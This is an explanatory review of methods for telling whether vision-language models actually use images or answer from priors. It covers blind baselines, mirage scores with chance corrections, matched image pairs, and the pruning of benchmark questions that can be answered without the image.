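# Telling perception from prior knowledge in evaluations of multimodal AI models

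## What it means for an answer to depend on the image

A vision-language model (VLM) is an AI model that takes images and text as input and produces text. Researchers mostly test how well a VLM perceives with visual question answering (VQA), in which they give the model a picture and a written question about it, then compare its reply with people's answers to the same question. A correct reply can be weak evidence of perception, because the wording of the question, the answer options and the model's general knowledge are sometimes enough to produce the same reply without the picture. Researchers call anything that lets a model predict the answer without the picture a prior. Over about a decade, they have developed tests for telling perception from priors, and these tests differ in what they can establish.

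### Why the language model can answer alone

Most current VLMs have three parts. An image encoder turns the picture into a list of numerical vectors. A small network, the projector, converts those vectors into the format the language model uses for words. The language model then processes them together with the question and writes a reply. *The Alignment Illusion in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) describes this design as typical.

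In the Qwen3-VL family, for example, the projector compresses each two-by-two block of image features into one "visual token", which the language model processes much like a word. According to the *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025), the Qwen team first trained only the projector, on about 67 billion tokens (pieces of text or image), while keeping the encoder and the language model frozen. The team then trained all three parts together on roughly two trillion more tokens. Before this joint training, the underlying language model had been trained on over 30 trillion tokens, according to the *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025).

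The language model that writes the answer was already trained to predict text before it received its first image, and nothing in the design forces it to use the visual tokens. Text-only training also teaches it a good deal about how things look. In *Learning to See Before Seeing*, Han, Tong and colleagues (2025) trained language models from scratch on text and then attached image encoders to them. They conclude that what a model learns about the visual world from text alone is sometimes enough for it to perform visual tasks without ever having seen an image.

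Liew, Suzuki and Tokui (2026) note in *Scaling Laws for Vision-Language Fusion* that more developers now mix images into training from the start. This probably does not remove the problem, since such a model still learns from a great deal of text. It does make the problem harder to study because, as Han and colleagues point out, joint training obscures which priors came from language.

### The kinds of prior

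In *VQA*, Agrawal, Lu and colleagues (2015) introduced the first large visual question answering dataset. They paid online workers to write three questions for each of 204,721 photographs, and collected ten answers to every question. A model's answer earned full credit if at least three of the ten people had given it, and partial credit if only one or two had.

The simplest prior is the overall frequency of answers. A program that answered "yes" to everything, including questions about colours and numbers, scored 29.66%. Choosing the most common answer for each type of question, as identified by its opening words, raised the score to 37.54%. *Making the V in VQA Matter* (Goyal, Khot and colleagues, 2016) reports that "tennis" was the correct answer to 41% of questions starting "What sport is", and "2" to 39% of those starting "How many". For questions starting "Do you see a", a program that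 always answered "yes" would be right 87% of the time without using the rest of the question or the image.

A model can answer some questions from general knowledge, without knowing the dataset's statistics. It can learn the likely answer to "What color is the banana?" from any large body of text. *Benchmark Designers Should “Train on the Test Set”* (Brown, Yang and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a question about the height of a refrigerator in a picture. Most refrigerators are about 150 to 180 cm tall, so a model can come close without measuring anything. This prior is strong in recent models. In *CounterCount* (2026), 16 VLMs counted some attribute of a familiar subject with 91.6% accuracy on normal images and 49.5% on images with an altered count, and most of the errors were the usual number.

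Multiple-choice tests add cues in the answer options. In the depth questions of CV-Bench, a test of visual skills, Brown and colleagues found that "keyboard" and "clothes" were correct every time they appeared. In *Where Do Vision Language Models Fail at 3D Reasoning?* (2026), the model Gemma4-31B scored 100% without the image on a five-option task with a fixed layout, where random guessing would score 20%. Options can also make the question unnecessary. *Mitigating Easy Option Bias in Multiple-Choice Question Answering* (2025) reports that vision-language models averaged 51.57% when given only the image and the options, against 61.11% when also given the question. Without the question, the models may well have used the image, but they could not have used it to work out what the question was asking.

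Finally, a model can answer from memorised test items. Most test sets are public, and training data comes largely from the internet. *MIRAGE* (2026) found that merely naming the dataset in the prompt raised accuracy significantly, and attributed this to learned dataset patterns and leaked test questions.

Using the question's wording is not always a fault. *Counterfactual VQA* (Niu, Tang and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes "good" language context, such as the inference that "what color" calls for a colour, from "bad" bias, such as associating bananas with yellow. Good context narrows the possible answers, but the model still needs the image to choose among them. Brown and colleagues similarly call a pattern a shortcut if it makes the image redundant in a task meant to measure vision, regardless of where the pattern comes from. For example, knowing how tall refrigerators are is useful in a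 kitchen, but it spoils a test of visual measurement because the model can answer without using the image.

### Why people write predictable questions

The 2015 question writers had instructions that should have prevented much of this. Agrawal and colleagues told them to stump a "smart robot" and to ask only questions that required the image to answer. But the writers were looking at the image as they wrote, and people ask about what they see. Someone who asks whether there is a clock tower in the picture has usually just noticed one, so the question itself is evidence about what the picture contains.

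Something conspicuously missing from an image can also prompt a question. In *Yin and Yang*, Zhang, Goyal and colleagues (2015) studied yes/no questions about clip-art scenes and found 22 that began "are there leaves on". Answering "no" to all of them gave 98.18% accuracy. Plenty of scenes had leafy trees, but people asked about leaves only when the trees were bare.

In the dataset for *Visual Dialog* (2016), the person asking questions saw only a one-line caption, while a partner who saw the photograph answered. "Yes" made up 46.96% of the yes/no answers, compared with 61.40% in the VQA dataset, where the askers saw the picture. The datasets differ in other ways too (one consists of conversations, the other of single questions), so hiding the picture may not account for all of the difference. But a lower share of "yes" is what we would expect if seeing the picture makes people more likely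 to ask questions whose answer is yes.

Some patterns in the answers would remain even if the question writer couldn't see the picture. In the clip-art scenes, the answer to "Is it raining?" was always "no" because the clip-art library contained no rain. Questions generated by a program also have patterns. Brown and colleagues found that over half the counting questions in VSI-Bench, a test of spatial understanding, had an answer of three or fewer.

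### Grounding as a counterfactual claim

An answer has perceptual grounding when it depends on the part of the input that makes it correct, and would change if a change to that part changed the right answer. For example, if a model replies "3" when asked how many bicycles are in a photograph of three, the reply is grounded only if the model would have answered differently had there been two. Accuracy alone cannot show this, because it covers only the pictures the model actually received.

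It is easy to confuse three claims: that the answer changes when the image changes, that the relevant part of the image causes the change, and that the new answer is correct. Suppose one of the three bicycles in the photograph is erased. One model switches to the correct answer, "2", but only because the retouched picture happens to resemble training photographs that went with "2", not because a bicycle is missing. Another model does respond to the missing bicycle, but miscounts the remaining two and wrongly answers "1".

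The distinction matters in practice when a model has memorised test items. Such a model may recognise the photograph and repeat the stored answer, "3", without counting the bicycles. If the photograph is withheld, the model may no longer give that answer, so in one sense the answer depended on the image. But a distinctive stain on the wall would have let the model recognise the photograph just as well as the bicycles did. *Contamination Detection for VLMs using Multi-Modal Semantic Perturbation* (2025) presents a test that exploits this weakness. The test changes the image and question without making them harder, and a model that merely memorised the original pair will fail on the new version.

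The question determines which part of the input is relevant, so the answer should not always follow the image. *Vision-Default, Prior-Override* (2026) uses pictures of recoloured objects, such as a blue strawberry, with two questions. A model should answer "blue" when asked what colour this strawberry is, and "red" when asked what colour a strawberry usually is, although the picture is the same.

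### The same point in probabilities

Let A be the answer, Q the question and I the image. P(A) is how often each answer occurs across the dataset, P(A|Q) is the distribution of answers given the question, and P(A|Q,I) is the distribution given both the question and the image. The best strategy that ignores images is to always choose the most likely answer under P(A|Q). This strategy does well on questions where one answer has a high probability.

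The same notation applies to a model's own output. If a model ignores the image, its P(A|Q,I) equals its P(A|Q) for every image, so a difference between the two shows that the image had some effect. This supports only the weakest of the claims about the bicycles, that the answer changes when the image does.

Niu and colleagues estimate how much the image contributed to an answer by taking the score a model gives that answer when it has both the question and the image, then subtracting the score it gives from the question alone. In an invented example with a picture of green bananas, "yellow" scores 5.0 with the image and 4.5 without it, while "green" scores 4.0 with the image and 1.0 without it. An ordinary model would answer "yellow", but after the subtraction "green" wins by 3.0 to 0.5. A neural network cannot process an absent input, so they had to replace it with a learned constant, which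 means that "without the image" is partly defined by the experimenter's choice.

Balancing P(A) in a lopsided dataset, for instance by making half of all yes/no answers "yes", does not stop a program from guessing well from the question alone. Goyal and colleagues report that questions starting "Is there a clock" had the answer "yes" 98% of the time, and questions starting "Is the man standing" had the answer "no" 69% of the time. Suppose a test has 28 clock questions and 72 standing questions with answers in these proportions, and with the opposite answer in all remaining cases. P(A) is then balanced, because about 50 of the 100 correct answers are "yes". A program that answers "yes" to every clock question and "no" to every standing question still gets about 77 right.

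The probability of each answer given the question, P(A|Q), has to be flat, so that the same question has different answers on different images. Zhang and colleagues set this requirement for yes/no questions in 2015, and the VQA v2 dataset extended it to photographs and to all types of question by pairing similar images that have different answers to the same question. In a multiple-choice test, Q has to include everything the model receives apart from the image, because the options can give clues to the answer even when each question is balanced.

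### A worked example

In this example, two models answer 100 "How many" questions. The correct answer to 39 of them is "2", the same share as in the first VQA dataset, but the rest of the split below is made up. One model always answers "2", and the other tries to count but does it badly.

| Correct answer | Questions | Right: always "2" | Right: poor counter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25 | 0 | 12 |
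| 2 | 39 | 39 | 15 |
| 3 | 16 | 0 | 6 |
| 4 | 10 | 0 | 3 |
| 5 or more | 10 | 0 | 3 |
| Total | 100 | 39 | 39 |

Both models score 39%, and removing the images may not distinguish them. The constant model still scores 39%, and so does the poor counter if it answers "2" whenever it has no image. The difference between accuracy with and without images is then zero for both models, even though the poor counter used every image it was given.

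The two models differ in which questions they get right. The poor counter is correct on 24 questions whose answer is not "2", while the constant model gets none of those right. Pairing every question with a second, similar picture that has a different correct count would also reveal the difference. The constant model could never get both members of a pair right, but the poor counter would do so for about 15 pairs in 100 (0.39 × 0.39) if its successes on the two pictures were independent.

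The constant model only slightly exaggerates how real models have behaved. Agrawal, Lu and colleagues (2015) found that a model given only the question scored 43.78% on "How many" questions, slightly better than the 40.33% for a model that also received the image. People looking at the image scored 86.32%. In *Don't Just Assume; Look and Answer*, Agrawal, Batra and colleagues (2017) described the models of the time as overwhelmingly answering "2" to such questions, whatever the object. *Where Do Vision Language Models Fail at 3D Reasoning?* reports that current VLMs still give constant answers that match the frequent labels when they receive no image.

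### Which test answers which question

No single test will catch every prior, so *What Does Multiple Choice Actually Measure?* (2026) uses each manipulation of a video test to check for a different problem. Removing or blanking the video tests whether the questions need it. Removing the question tests for bias in the answer labels, and reordering or renumbering the options tests for sensitivity to position and format. The wider set of methods can be divided in a similar way. The last row of the table concerns latent capability, which is what a model can do but does not do under ordinary prompting.

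| Test | Question it answers |
|---|---|
| Withholding the image | How much of the score can the model reach without it? |
| Training a text-only model on the test's own questions | Which questions have wording or options that predict the answer? |
| Shuffling inputs | Does it matter that the model received this image, or these parts in this order? |
| Matched pairs of images | When the right answer changes, does the model's answer change with it? |
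| Changing the usual answer between training and test | Did the model learn to recognise things, or learn which answers are common? |
| Attribution, which assigns credit to parts of the input | Which parts of the image does the answer rest on? |
| Probes, small classifiers that read a model's internal states | Does the model encode the right information even when it answers wrongly? |
| Elicitation by prompting, tools or fine-tuning | Can the model do something that ordinary prompting does not bring out? |

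## Withholding the image

The most direct way to find out how much of a score depends on the image is to remove the image and ask the same questions again. The result depends on what researchers put in the image's place, what they tell the model, and how they compare the two scores.

### What to put in the image's place

A null input carries no information relevant to the question. Researchers can send the question as text alone or with a picture that shows nothing, such as a black, white or grey rectangle or random noise.

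Text alone is usually the cleanest choice, but some models require an image. *HumanVQA* (Kang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 models on 960 questions. Twelve accepted text alone, and the other eight, which needed an image, were given a plain mid-grey one of the original size.

If a test replaces a photograph with a white rectangle and the model says there are no dogs in it, the model is right about what it received, but the test will usually mark it wrong. The model will also get undeserved points whenever the original photograph had no dogs. A black rectangle could pass for a photograph taken at night. Random noise resembles almost nothing in a model's training data, so the model may go wrong because the input is strange rather than because information is missing. Giving the model only the text causes a milder form of this problem, because models train on a lot of text without pictures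 but probably on few questions about "this image" with no image attached.

Fu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing Is Not Reasoning*, ran eight openly available models on nine benchmarks with no image, a white image and a noise image, then averaged the three results into one baseline. They treat all three as noisy estimates of the accuracy a model can reach without visual evidence. If that is right, the average varies less than any single result. But if a model guesses when given no image and declines to answer when given a blank one, the average doesn't represent either behaviour. Fu and colleagues also list the text-only scores separately, which avoids this problem.

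### What to tell the model

Researchers can tell the model that the image is missing and ask it to guess, or they can ask the question as if the image were there. *MIRAGE*, a March 2026 paper from a group at Stanford University, compares the two approaches, calling the first guess mode and the second mirage mode.

In mirage mode, the group kept the usual instructions but left out the images. For MicroVQA, a test about microscope images, the instructions described the model as an expert in microscopy, named the dataset, and required exactly one answer. In guess mode, the group used the same instructions but added a notice that the image was missing and asked the model to give its best guess and its reason.

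The group made this comparison with one model, GPT-5.1, on three benchmarks: MicroVQA, MedXpertQA-MM (expert-level medical questions with clinical images) and MMMU-Pro (academic questions in 30 subjects). The model was less accurate in guess mode than in mirage mode on all three. On MMMU-Pro, accuracy was higher in mirage mode for 23 subjects and in guess mode for five, with two ties. If the modes were equally good and the subjects independent, a split that lopsided would occur about one time in a thousand.

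The Stanford group suggests that the model works in two different ways. When told the image is missing, it reasons cautiously from the explicit clues in the question. When it answers as if it had the image, it also draws on hidden patterns in the test. This is plausible, but the difference could instead come from the wording of the guess prompt, which is longer, demands a written reason, and contradicts the instruction to answer from the image. The group did not examine the model's internal states and describes its account of the mechanism as inferential.

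People who build tests commonly use guess mode to find questions that do not need the image. Whatever the explanation, the result suggests that this method will miss some of them. Running both modes and taking the higher score would give a better estimate of how well a model can score without the image.

### Models that describe missing images

Mirage mode also shows whether a model detects that the image is missing. To measure this, the Stanford group wrote Phantom-0, a set of 200 open-ended questions in 20 categories about images that were never attached, such as what type of fracture is visible in a chest X-ray. If a question could be mistaken for a general one, such as what phase the moon is in, the group added an instruction to answer from the image. They then used GPT-5 to check whether each reply mentioned the missing image or expressed any uncertainty. The mirage rate is the share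 of replies that did neither.

The models, which included GPT-5, Gemini-3-Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Claude Opus 4.5 and variants of these, all had average mirage rates above 60%. Adding a common instruction to base statements on the visual evidence raised most of the rates to between 90% and 100%. The same companies' chat interfaces detected the missing image more often, but much of that advantage disappeared when the prompt stated that it had one attachment.

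The replies were often very specific. Gemini-3-Pro read out a Texas licence plate, BYR 3342, and counted exactly 98 people in a crowd. When asked to identify the tissue on a slide, GPT-5 reported kidney and Claude Sonnet 4.5 reported heart muscle. The group also asked Gemini-3-Pro to diagnose five kinds of missing medical image, 200 times each, and diseases outnumbered normal findings. The prompt may partly explain this, since it claimed that an image was attached and asked for a "final diagnosis". *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026) proposes another reason, that a model fills in the missing image from the question and that the filled-in image leans towards noteworthy findings. This would fit with people's tendency to ask about whatever stands out.

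The mirage rate measures whether a model indicates that it has no image. It doesn't measure accuracy, because a question about an X-ray that doesn't exist has no correct answer. The rate is probably a little too high, because GPT-5 checked replies only for a statement that the image was missing or a sign of doubt. A confident reply that described nothing visual would therefore also count as a mirage.

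*Detect Before You Leap* (2026) uses "mirage rate" differently, to mean the share of all test inputs that a detector wrongly passes to the VLM when the image is blank, noisy or unrelated to the question. Three quarters of the test inputs have such images, so a detector that lets everything through has a mirage rate of 75%. A reported rate of 15% would mean that the detector had let through 20% of these bad inputs. These rates cannot be compared with the ones for Phantom-0.

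### Trained blind or tested blind

All the models discussed so far were trained with images and then tested without them. An older version of the test uses a model that receives no images in training either.

Goyal and colleagues reported such a comparison in 2016 on the original VQA dataset. Always giving the most common answer, "yes", scored 27.38%. A model they trained on the questions and answers alone scored 48.21%. The winner of that year's VQA challenge, which also used the images, scored highest, at 60.36%. The model without images therefore reached about 80% of the top score.

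The 12-point gap between the blind model and the winning model makes the images look more useful than they were, because the winning model also had a better design and a more powerful image network. A model that received the images but was otherwise built much like the blind one scored 54.40%, so in this closer comparison the images added about six points.

Training a model blind shows how well the wording of the questions predicts the answers in a particular dataset, given many examples to learn from. The model can pick up patterns that a sighted model never learned, so a high score is evidence about the dataset rather than about any sighted model. Blind training also avoids the problem of a strange null input, since the model has never received anything else. Testing a sighted model blind shows what that model can do with whatever it has learned, including general knowledge that a small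 network from 2016 did not have. The Stanford group used both tests, and their text-only radiology model is a modern counterpart of the 2016 network.

### The mirage score

The Stanford group defined the mirage score as a model's accuracy without the images divided by its accuracy with them. They calculated it for four models (GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro) on six benchmarks: the three from the guess-mode comparison, a set of yes/no questions about radiology images called VQA-RAD, and two video tests, Video-MMMU and Video-MME. On average, the models kept 70–80% of their accuracy without the images. The averages for individual benchmarks ranged from 60% to 99%, with the medical ones towards the top.

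This ratio doesn't correct for lucky guesses. On a test with five options per question, a model that guesses at random without the images scores 20% on average. If it scores 60% with the images, its mirage score is 33% (20 ÷ 60), even though all its correct answers without them were guesses.

To correct for this, suppose that a model knows the answers to a share k of the questions and guesses evenly among the options on the rest. If the chance level is c, its accuracy is k + (1 − k)c, which means that k = (accuracy − c) / (1 − c). Dividing the blind k by the sighted k gives:

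corrected ratio = (blind accuracy − c) / (sighted accuracy − c)

The random guesser now scores (20 − 20) / (60 − 20), which is zero. A model that scores 45% blind and 60% sighted on the same test has a mirage score of 75% but a corrected ratio of 25/40, or 62.5%.

*MIRAGE* gives enough detail to apply this to three models on three benchmarks, because it reports how many questions each model answered correctly without the image. Those questions were then removed from the tests. The table uses a chance rate of 20% for the two five-option benchmarks and 25% for the four-option MMMU-Pro.

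| Benchmark | Model | Blind | Sighted | Mirage score | Corrected ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MicroVQA | GPT-5.1 | 43.8% | 61.5% | 71% | 57% |
| MicroVQA | Gemini-2.5-Pro | 44.9% | 63.5% | 71% | 57% |
| MicroVQA | Gemini-3-Pro | 32.1% | 68.8% | 47% | 25% |
| MedXpertQA-MM | GPT-5.1 | 43.9% | 65.5% | 67% | 52% |
| MedXpertQA-MM | Gemini-2.5-Pro | 49.2% | 65.9% | 75% | 64% |
| MedXpertQA-MM | Gemini-3-Pro | 37.9% | 77.8% | 49% | 31% |
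| MMMU-Pro | GPT-5.1 | 47.9% | 76.0% | 63% | 45% |
| MMMU-Pro | Gemini-2.5-Pro | 49.6% | 68.0% | 73% | 57% |
| MMMU-Pro | Gemini-3-Pro | 44.6% | 81.0% | 55% | 35% |

The average falls from 63% to 47% after the correction. That is still high for tests meant to measure vision, but well below 70–80%.

The counts also conflict with one of the paper's main claims, that blind accuracy was always larger than the extra accuracy the images added. If that were true, every mirage score would be above 50%, but Gemini-3-Pro's is below 50% on both medical benchmarks. The counts may come from a separate run. Even so, the claim seems to hold less generally than the paper suggests.

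Luck matters even more on VQA-RAD, where random guessing scores 50%. A hypothetical model that scored 70% with images would get a mirage score of 71% by guessing randomly without them. The Stanford group attribute the high medical scores to the difficulty of writing expert questions and to the role of statistics in medicine. Chance probably explains part of the VQA-RAD score too.

Even after the correction, models can keep most of their score on some benchmarks without seeing the images. In the study by Fu and colleagues, the eight open models averaged 46.5% on MMMU, the benchmark from which MMMU-Pro derives, and 42.7% without the images. After subtracting the chance level of about 25% from both scores, the models still kept 82% of their accuracy without the images. One small model, InternVL3.5-1B, did better without the images than with them. Fu and colleagues think that models in this family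 recall MMMU answers from their text training and that the image interferes with this recall.

### When the chance level is hard to set

The formula assumes that a guessing model spreads its guesses evenly, but real models often repeat one answer. In the 3D-reasoning study from October 2026 in which Gemma4-31B scored 100% blind, researchers removed the images from several tasks about objects made of coloured blocks. On one task with two possible answers, all three models tested gave the same answer every time and scored 51%. On a task that asked for the number of visible floors, they always answered "3" and scored 43%. That is higher than random guessing would be expected to score, because "3" was the most common correct answer.

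For tasks like these, a useful second baseline is the score from always giving the most common answer. This score reflects more than luck, because knowing which answer is most common is itself a prior. Subtracting it from a model's score shows what the model can do beyond repeating that answer. Subtracting the score expected from random chance instead shows everything the model can do beyond guessing, including any benefit from knowing the most common answer.

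The corrected ratio also becomes erratic when sighted accuracy is close to chance. In *HumanVQA*, CLIP-B/16 scored 57.3% with images and 48.6% without on two-option questions. Its mirage score is 85% and its corrected ratio is -19%. Neither number means much, because the calculation divides one small difference by another. With 960 questions, a score near 50% has a margin of error of about three points. In such cases it is better to report both accuracies and the difference between them.

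Counting a question as answered if any of several models gets it right also increases the effect of lucky guesses. *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* reports that, for 46.1% of the questions in ten domains, at least one of five commercial models could answer without the image. If five models guessed independently on four-option questions, at least one would be right 76% of the time. The figure is much stronger evidence of prior knowledge for open-ended questions, where lucky guesses are rare. The same study found that images raised accuracy by 1.2 to 77.3 percentage points depending on the domain, so a single average is a poor guide to any one domain.

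### Open and multiple-choice questions

Kołos, Statkiewicz and colleagues (2026), in *Jako Tako or Fluent?*, show how much the blind score depends on question format. They wrote 2,366 multiple-choice, yes/no and open-ended questions about Polish culture and language. They then removed the images and left the prompts unchanged, as in mirage mode. The table gives the accuracy of four models with and without the image.

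| Model | Multiple choice | Yes/no | Open-ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-397B, with reasoning | 65.9% → 29.1% | 83.9% → 54.2% | 64.5% → 12.1% |
| Gemma-4-31B, with reasoning | 64.1% → 24.1% | 80.5% → 54.1% | 55.7% → 7.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 62.5% → 24.0% | 78.7% → 52.2% | 56.6% → 7.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 61.3% → 4.4% | 80.5% → 48.3% | 54.9% → 1.0% |
| Random guessing | 0.4% | 50.0% | 0.0% |

The yes/no scores are the highest without the image, but they are also the closest to chance. The open-ended scores are the lowest, yet a model that answers 12% of such questions correctly has probably inferred something from the text. Blind accuracies alone are therefore a misleading guide to which format's text reveals more about the answer.

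The multiple-choice column has an unusually low chance level because Kołos and colleagues asked each question several times, shifting the options by one place each time, and gave credit only if the model chose the right answer in every arrangement. A model that guesses independently each time on a four-option question has a 1 in 256 chance of getting credit (1/4 × 1/4 × 1/4 × 1/4). This method also stops a model from scoring well by always choosing the same letter.

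But a model can guess consistently without knowing the answer. If it finds one of the four options more plausible and picks that option wherever it appears, it will be right in every arrangement for about a quarter of the questions. For Qwen3.5-397B, the corrected ratio is 44% with the official chance level of 0.4%, but 10% with a chance level of 25%. The true figure depends on how the model guesses, which the accuracy does not measure.

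Multiple-choice questions can also reveal the answer to a blind model. The most extreme case is Gemma4-31B's perfect score in the 3D-reasoning study. The task was to work out the volume of an object made of blocks, and the researchers always put the correct volume third among five options. Without any images, the model chose the third option every time. If the options had been shuffled, it would have scored about 20% this way. With the images but no options, it got only 35% right.

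Singla, Garg and colleagues (2026), in *Do Vision-Language Models See or Guess?*, found that models scored very low on open-ended questions without the image. They took 540 images with their original questions from 21 public benchmarks and had Gemini-2.5-Pro write four new questions about each image, so that only the questions varied. Three of the new questions drew on the original question to different degrees, and the fourth was based on the image alone. Six small open models scored 40–69% on the original questions with the image and 5–9% without it. On the new questions, they scored between about 1% and 9% without the image.

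These results look like the opposite of those in *MIRAGE*, but the two studies differ in almost every respect. The Stanford group tested large commercial models, mostly on multiple-choice questions. Singla and colleagues ran the blind test only on small open models, partly to save money, and had another language model judge the free-form answers. They conclude that nobody can answer their questions from the text alone. The evidence supports this for the six models they tested, but a larger model with more general knowledge might do better.

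The study also shows that the ratio of blind to sighted accuracy can mislead when used to compare benchmarks. The questions written from the image alone should be the hardest to answer blind, and blind scores on them were lower than on the original questions. But sighted accuracy fell by a larger proportion for five of the six models, so their ratios rose. Phi-4 Multimodal's ratio, for example, rose from 10% to 30% because the new questions were too hard for it even with the image. Its sighted accuracy fell from 49.8% to 10.0%, while its blind accuracy fell from 5.2% to 3.0%.

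Open-ended questions do not guarantee a low blind score either. The model that Goyal and colleagues trained without images scored 48.21% on open-ended questions, because many of the answers were "yes", "no" or a small number. The blind score depends on how many answers are plausible given the question. In the study by Fu and colleagues, models without the image scored 38.2% on CLEVR, where the questions are about simple geometric shapes, and 1.6% on RefCOCO, where the task is to describe a marked part of a photograph.

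### Newer models

The Stanford group calculated mirage scores for four models from 2025. Kang and colleagues tested two models from 2026 on questions with two options each. Without the image, accuracy fell from 93.5% to 55.2% for Gemini-3.8-Flash and from 88.4% to 54.3% for GPT-6-Luna. Their mirage scores would be 59% and 61%, close to the Stanford results. If the 50% expected by chance is subtracted from each accuracy, the ratios drop to 12% and 11%.

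The low blind scores seem to come mainly from the questions, so they don't show that newer models depend more on the image. All 20 models in the study, including much older and smaller ones, scored between 49% and 60% without the image. Kang and colleagues drew the questions from ten benchmarks, several of which test fine details, spatial relations or negation, and kept only the right answer and one randomly chosen wrong answer for each.

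One of the 20 comparisons is flawed. The researchers could no longer use Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite by the time of the blind test, so they compared its sighted answers with blind answers from a later model, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite. Companies regularly withdraw commercial models, which is a good reason to run both halves of the test at the same time.

### What a correct blind answer shows

If a model answers a question correctly without the image, the question does not require the image, but the model may still use the image when it has one. Similarly, a person can say what colour bananas are with their eyes closed, but will still look if asked about the banana on the table.

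Suppose that a model answers 60 of 100 questions correctly with images and 45 without. The two sets of correct answers might have as few as five questions in common, or as many as 45, so the scores alone don't show how many of the 60 correct answers came from the text. Even on the shared questions, the model may have used the image to reach an answer that it could also have guessed. *Mirage Probes* (2026) says of its own labels that, when the image is present, the output alone cannot show whether the model relied on it, so a comparison with the reply given without the image is only a proxy. The Stanford group also say they do not claim that models never use images.

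A model's individual blind answers can still be useful. Kang and colleagues used them to check whether guessing could explain a pattern in models' mistakes. They had compared those mistakes with the mistakes of two groups of people: one saw each image for 80 milliseconds, and the other read the question first and then looked for as long as they liked. Models that read the image and question together tended to make mistakes more like those of the people with unlimited time. Dual encoders, which process the image and text separately and then measure how well they match, made mistakes more like those of the people who had only a glimpse.

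To rule out guessing from the text, the researchers repeated the analysis using only the questions that each model had answered wrongly without the image, between 317 and 498 per model. Their index is positive when a model's mistakes resemble those of people who took their time, and negative when they resemble those of people who had only a glimpse. The average moved from 0.054 to 0.037 for the models that read image and question together, and from −0.068 to −0.057 for the dual encoders. The difference between the two groups shrank a little but remained.

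Removing questions answered correctly without the image is a reasonable check on a group of models, but a rough filter. With two options, a model that guesses at random still gets about half the questions right, so the filter throws out many questions that do need the image. A disproportionate number of the remaining questions are ones where the obvious guess is wrong. Filtering can also change individual models' results considerably, as when Gemini-3.8-Flash's index dropped from 0.189 to 0.055.

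A low blind score is ambiguous too, because a model may decline to answer. Suppose a model declines 60 of 100 four-option questions and gets 20 of the other 40 right. If refusals count as mistakes, it scores 20%, which is below the 25% expected from guessing. But it scored 50% on the questions it answered, and it would have finished with about 35% if it had guessed on the rest. These figures suggest quite different things about the questions, so researchers should report a model's refusal rate alongside its accuracy.

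Claude Sonnet 5 scored 4.4% on the Polish multiple-choice questions. This may be partly because it refused to answer some of them, although it could also have changed its answer when the order of the options changed. It scored close to 50% on the yes/no questions, which suggests that it usually answered those.

A model should decline to answer when someone forgets to attach an image, and both *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* and *Detect Before You Leap* propose ways to make models do this more often. A model that learns to decline will get a lower blind score, even if it uses images exactly as before.

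## Finding and removing questions that can be answered blind

Researchers also use blind runs to repair tests. They find the questions that models can answer without the image, then delete or rewrite them. But an ordinary blind run misses many of these questions, and a filter that deletes every question a model happened to get right blind will also delete many that need the image.

### Training a blind model on the test's own questions

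A model that is new to a test hasn't learned the patterns in how people or programs wrote its questions, so its blind score is only a lower bound on what the text reveals. In a typical check, *SuperMemory-VQA* (2026), a test of memory for first-person video, gave Qwen3-8B only the text of 1,017 four-option questions. The model scored 23.8%, slightly below the 25% expected from chance, and the paper concludes that the questions leak very little about their answers. The result suggests that this model could not answer them from general knowledge, but it is weak evidence against patterns that a model could learn by studying more of the questions.

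Brown and colleagues found that training Qwen2.5-7B on the text of VSI-Bench, the test of spatial understanding from video, raised its score without the video from 25.0% to 56.4%. Always giving the most common answer would have scored 34.0%.

They split the test into five parts, fine-tuned the model on the questions, options and correct answers from four parts, then had it answer the questions in the fifth. They repeated this until each part had been left out once, so every question went to a copy of the model that had not trained on it. The model therefore couldn't score well by memorising individual answers and had to use patterns that hold across questions. The procedure takes about 20 minutes on four data-centre GPUs.

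| Blind model | CV-Bench | VSI-Bench | MMMU | VideoMME |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 40.1% | 25.0% | 34.9% | 35.3% |
| Trained on the test's text | 73.4% | 56.4% | 43.5% | 41.7% |
| Gain in points | 33.3 | 31.4 | 8.6 | 6.4 |

These figures come from the first version of the paper, from November 2025. Brown and colleagues later revised the gains. The two benchmarks with the largest gains use question templates, which tend to repeat the same patterns. People and language models wrote the questions in the other two.

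A small gain doesn't mean that a test needs its images. Models seem to answer many MMMU questions from general knowledge, and a 7-billion-parameter model can't learn much of that knowledge from a few hundred more questions. An ordinary blind run with a large model finds such questions better, so a thorough audit needs both methods.

To see whether a VLM could learn a test's patterns too, Brown and colleagues fine-tuned LLaVA-Video-7B on 10,000 similar questions about other scenes. Its accuracy on VSI-Bench rose almost as much without the video (18.8 points, from 25.9% to 44.7%) as with it (20.4 points, from 36.7% to 57.1%), so the gain with the video is weak evidence of better spatial understanding.

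### Scoring and pruning questions

The same procedure gives each question a bias score, which is the probability that the blind model assigned to the correct answer when the question was in the left-out part. This score is more informative than whether the model was right, because a model that spreads its probability evenly over four options can still pick the right one by chance, and the question then scores only 0.25. A score of 0.95 means that the text alone almost determines the answer.

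To prune VSI-Bench, Brown and colleagues computed bias scores with a simpler model, a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees. Its inputs included the type of object in the question and that object's average size in the training parts. The random forest was less accurate than the language model on VSI-Bench (43.5%) but slightly more accurate on CV-Bench (75.5%), and researchers can see which features it uses. For questions about an object's size, the average size for that type of object accounted for 97% of the total feature importance. Dishwashers in the test measured 90 cm, give or take 3 cm, so the word "dishwasher" was almost enough to answer the question. Ceiling lights varied far more in size and received low bias scores.

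Each round of pruning removes a small batch of questions with high bias scores, retrains the blind model on the rest and recalculates all the scores. Pruning stops when it reaches a preset limit on removals or when no high scores remain. Recalculating matters because each removal changes the patterns in the remaining questions. For instance, if "2" is the most common answer to counting questions, deleting many questions with that answer could make "3" the best guess.

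Brown and colleagues removed 937 of 3,056 questions in this way, including 37% of the counting questions and 26% of those about the order in which objects appear. The gap between accuracy with and without the video grew from 12.4 to 16.6 points for the fine-tuned LLaVA-Video-7B, but barely changed for the original model, from 10.8 to 11.0. Pruning therefore seems to help mainly with models that have learned the test's patterns, and it only partly solves the problem even for them. On the pruned test, fine-tuning still raised blind accuracy by 11.7 points, about two thirds of the 17.4-point improvement with the video.

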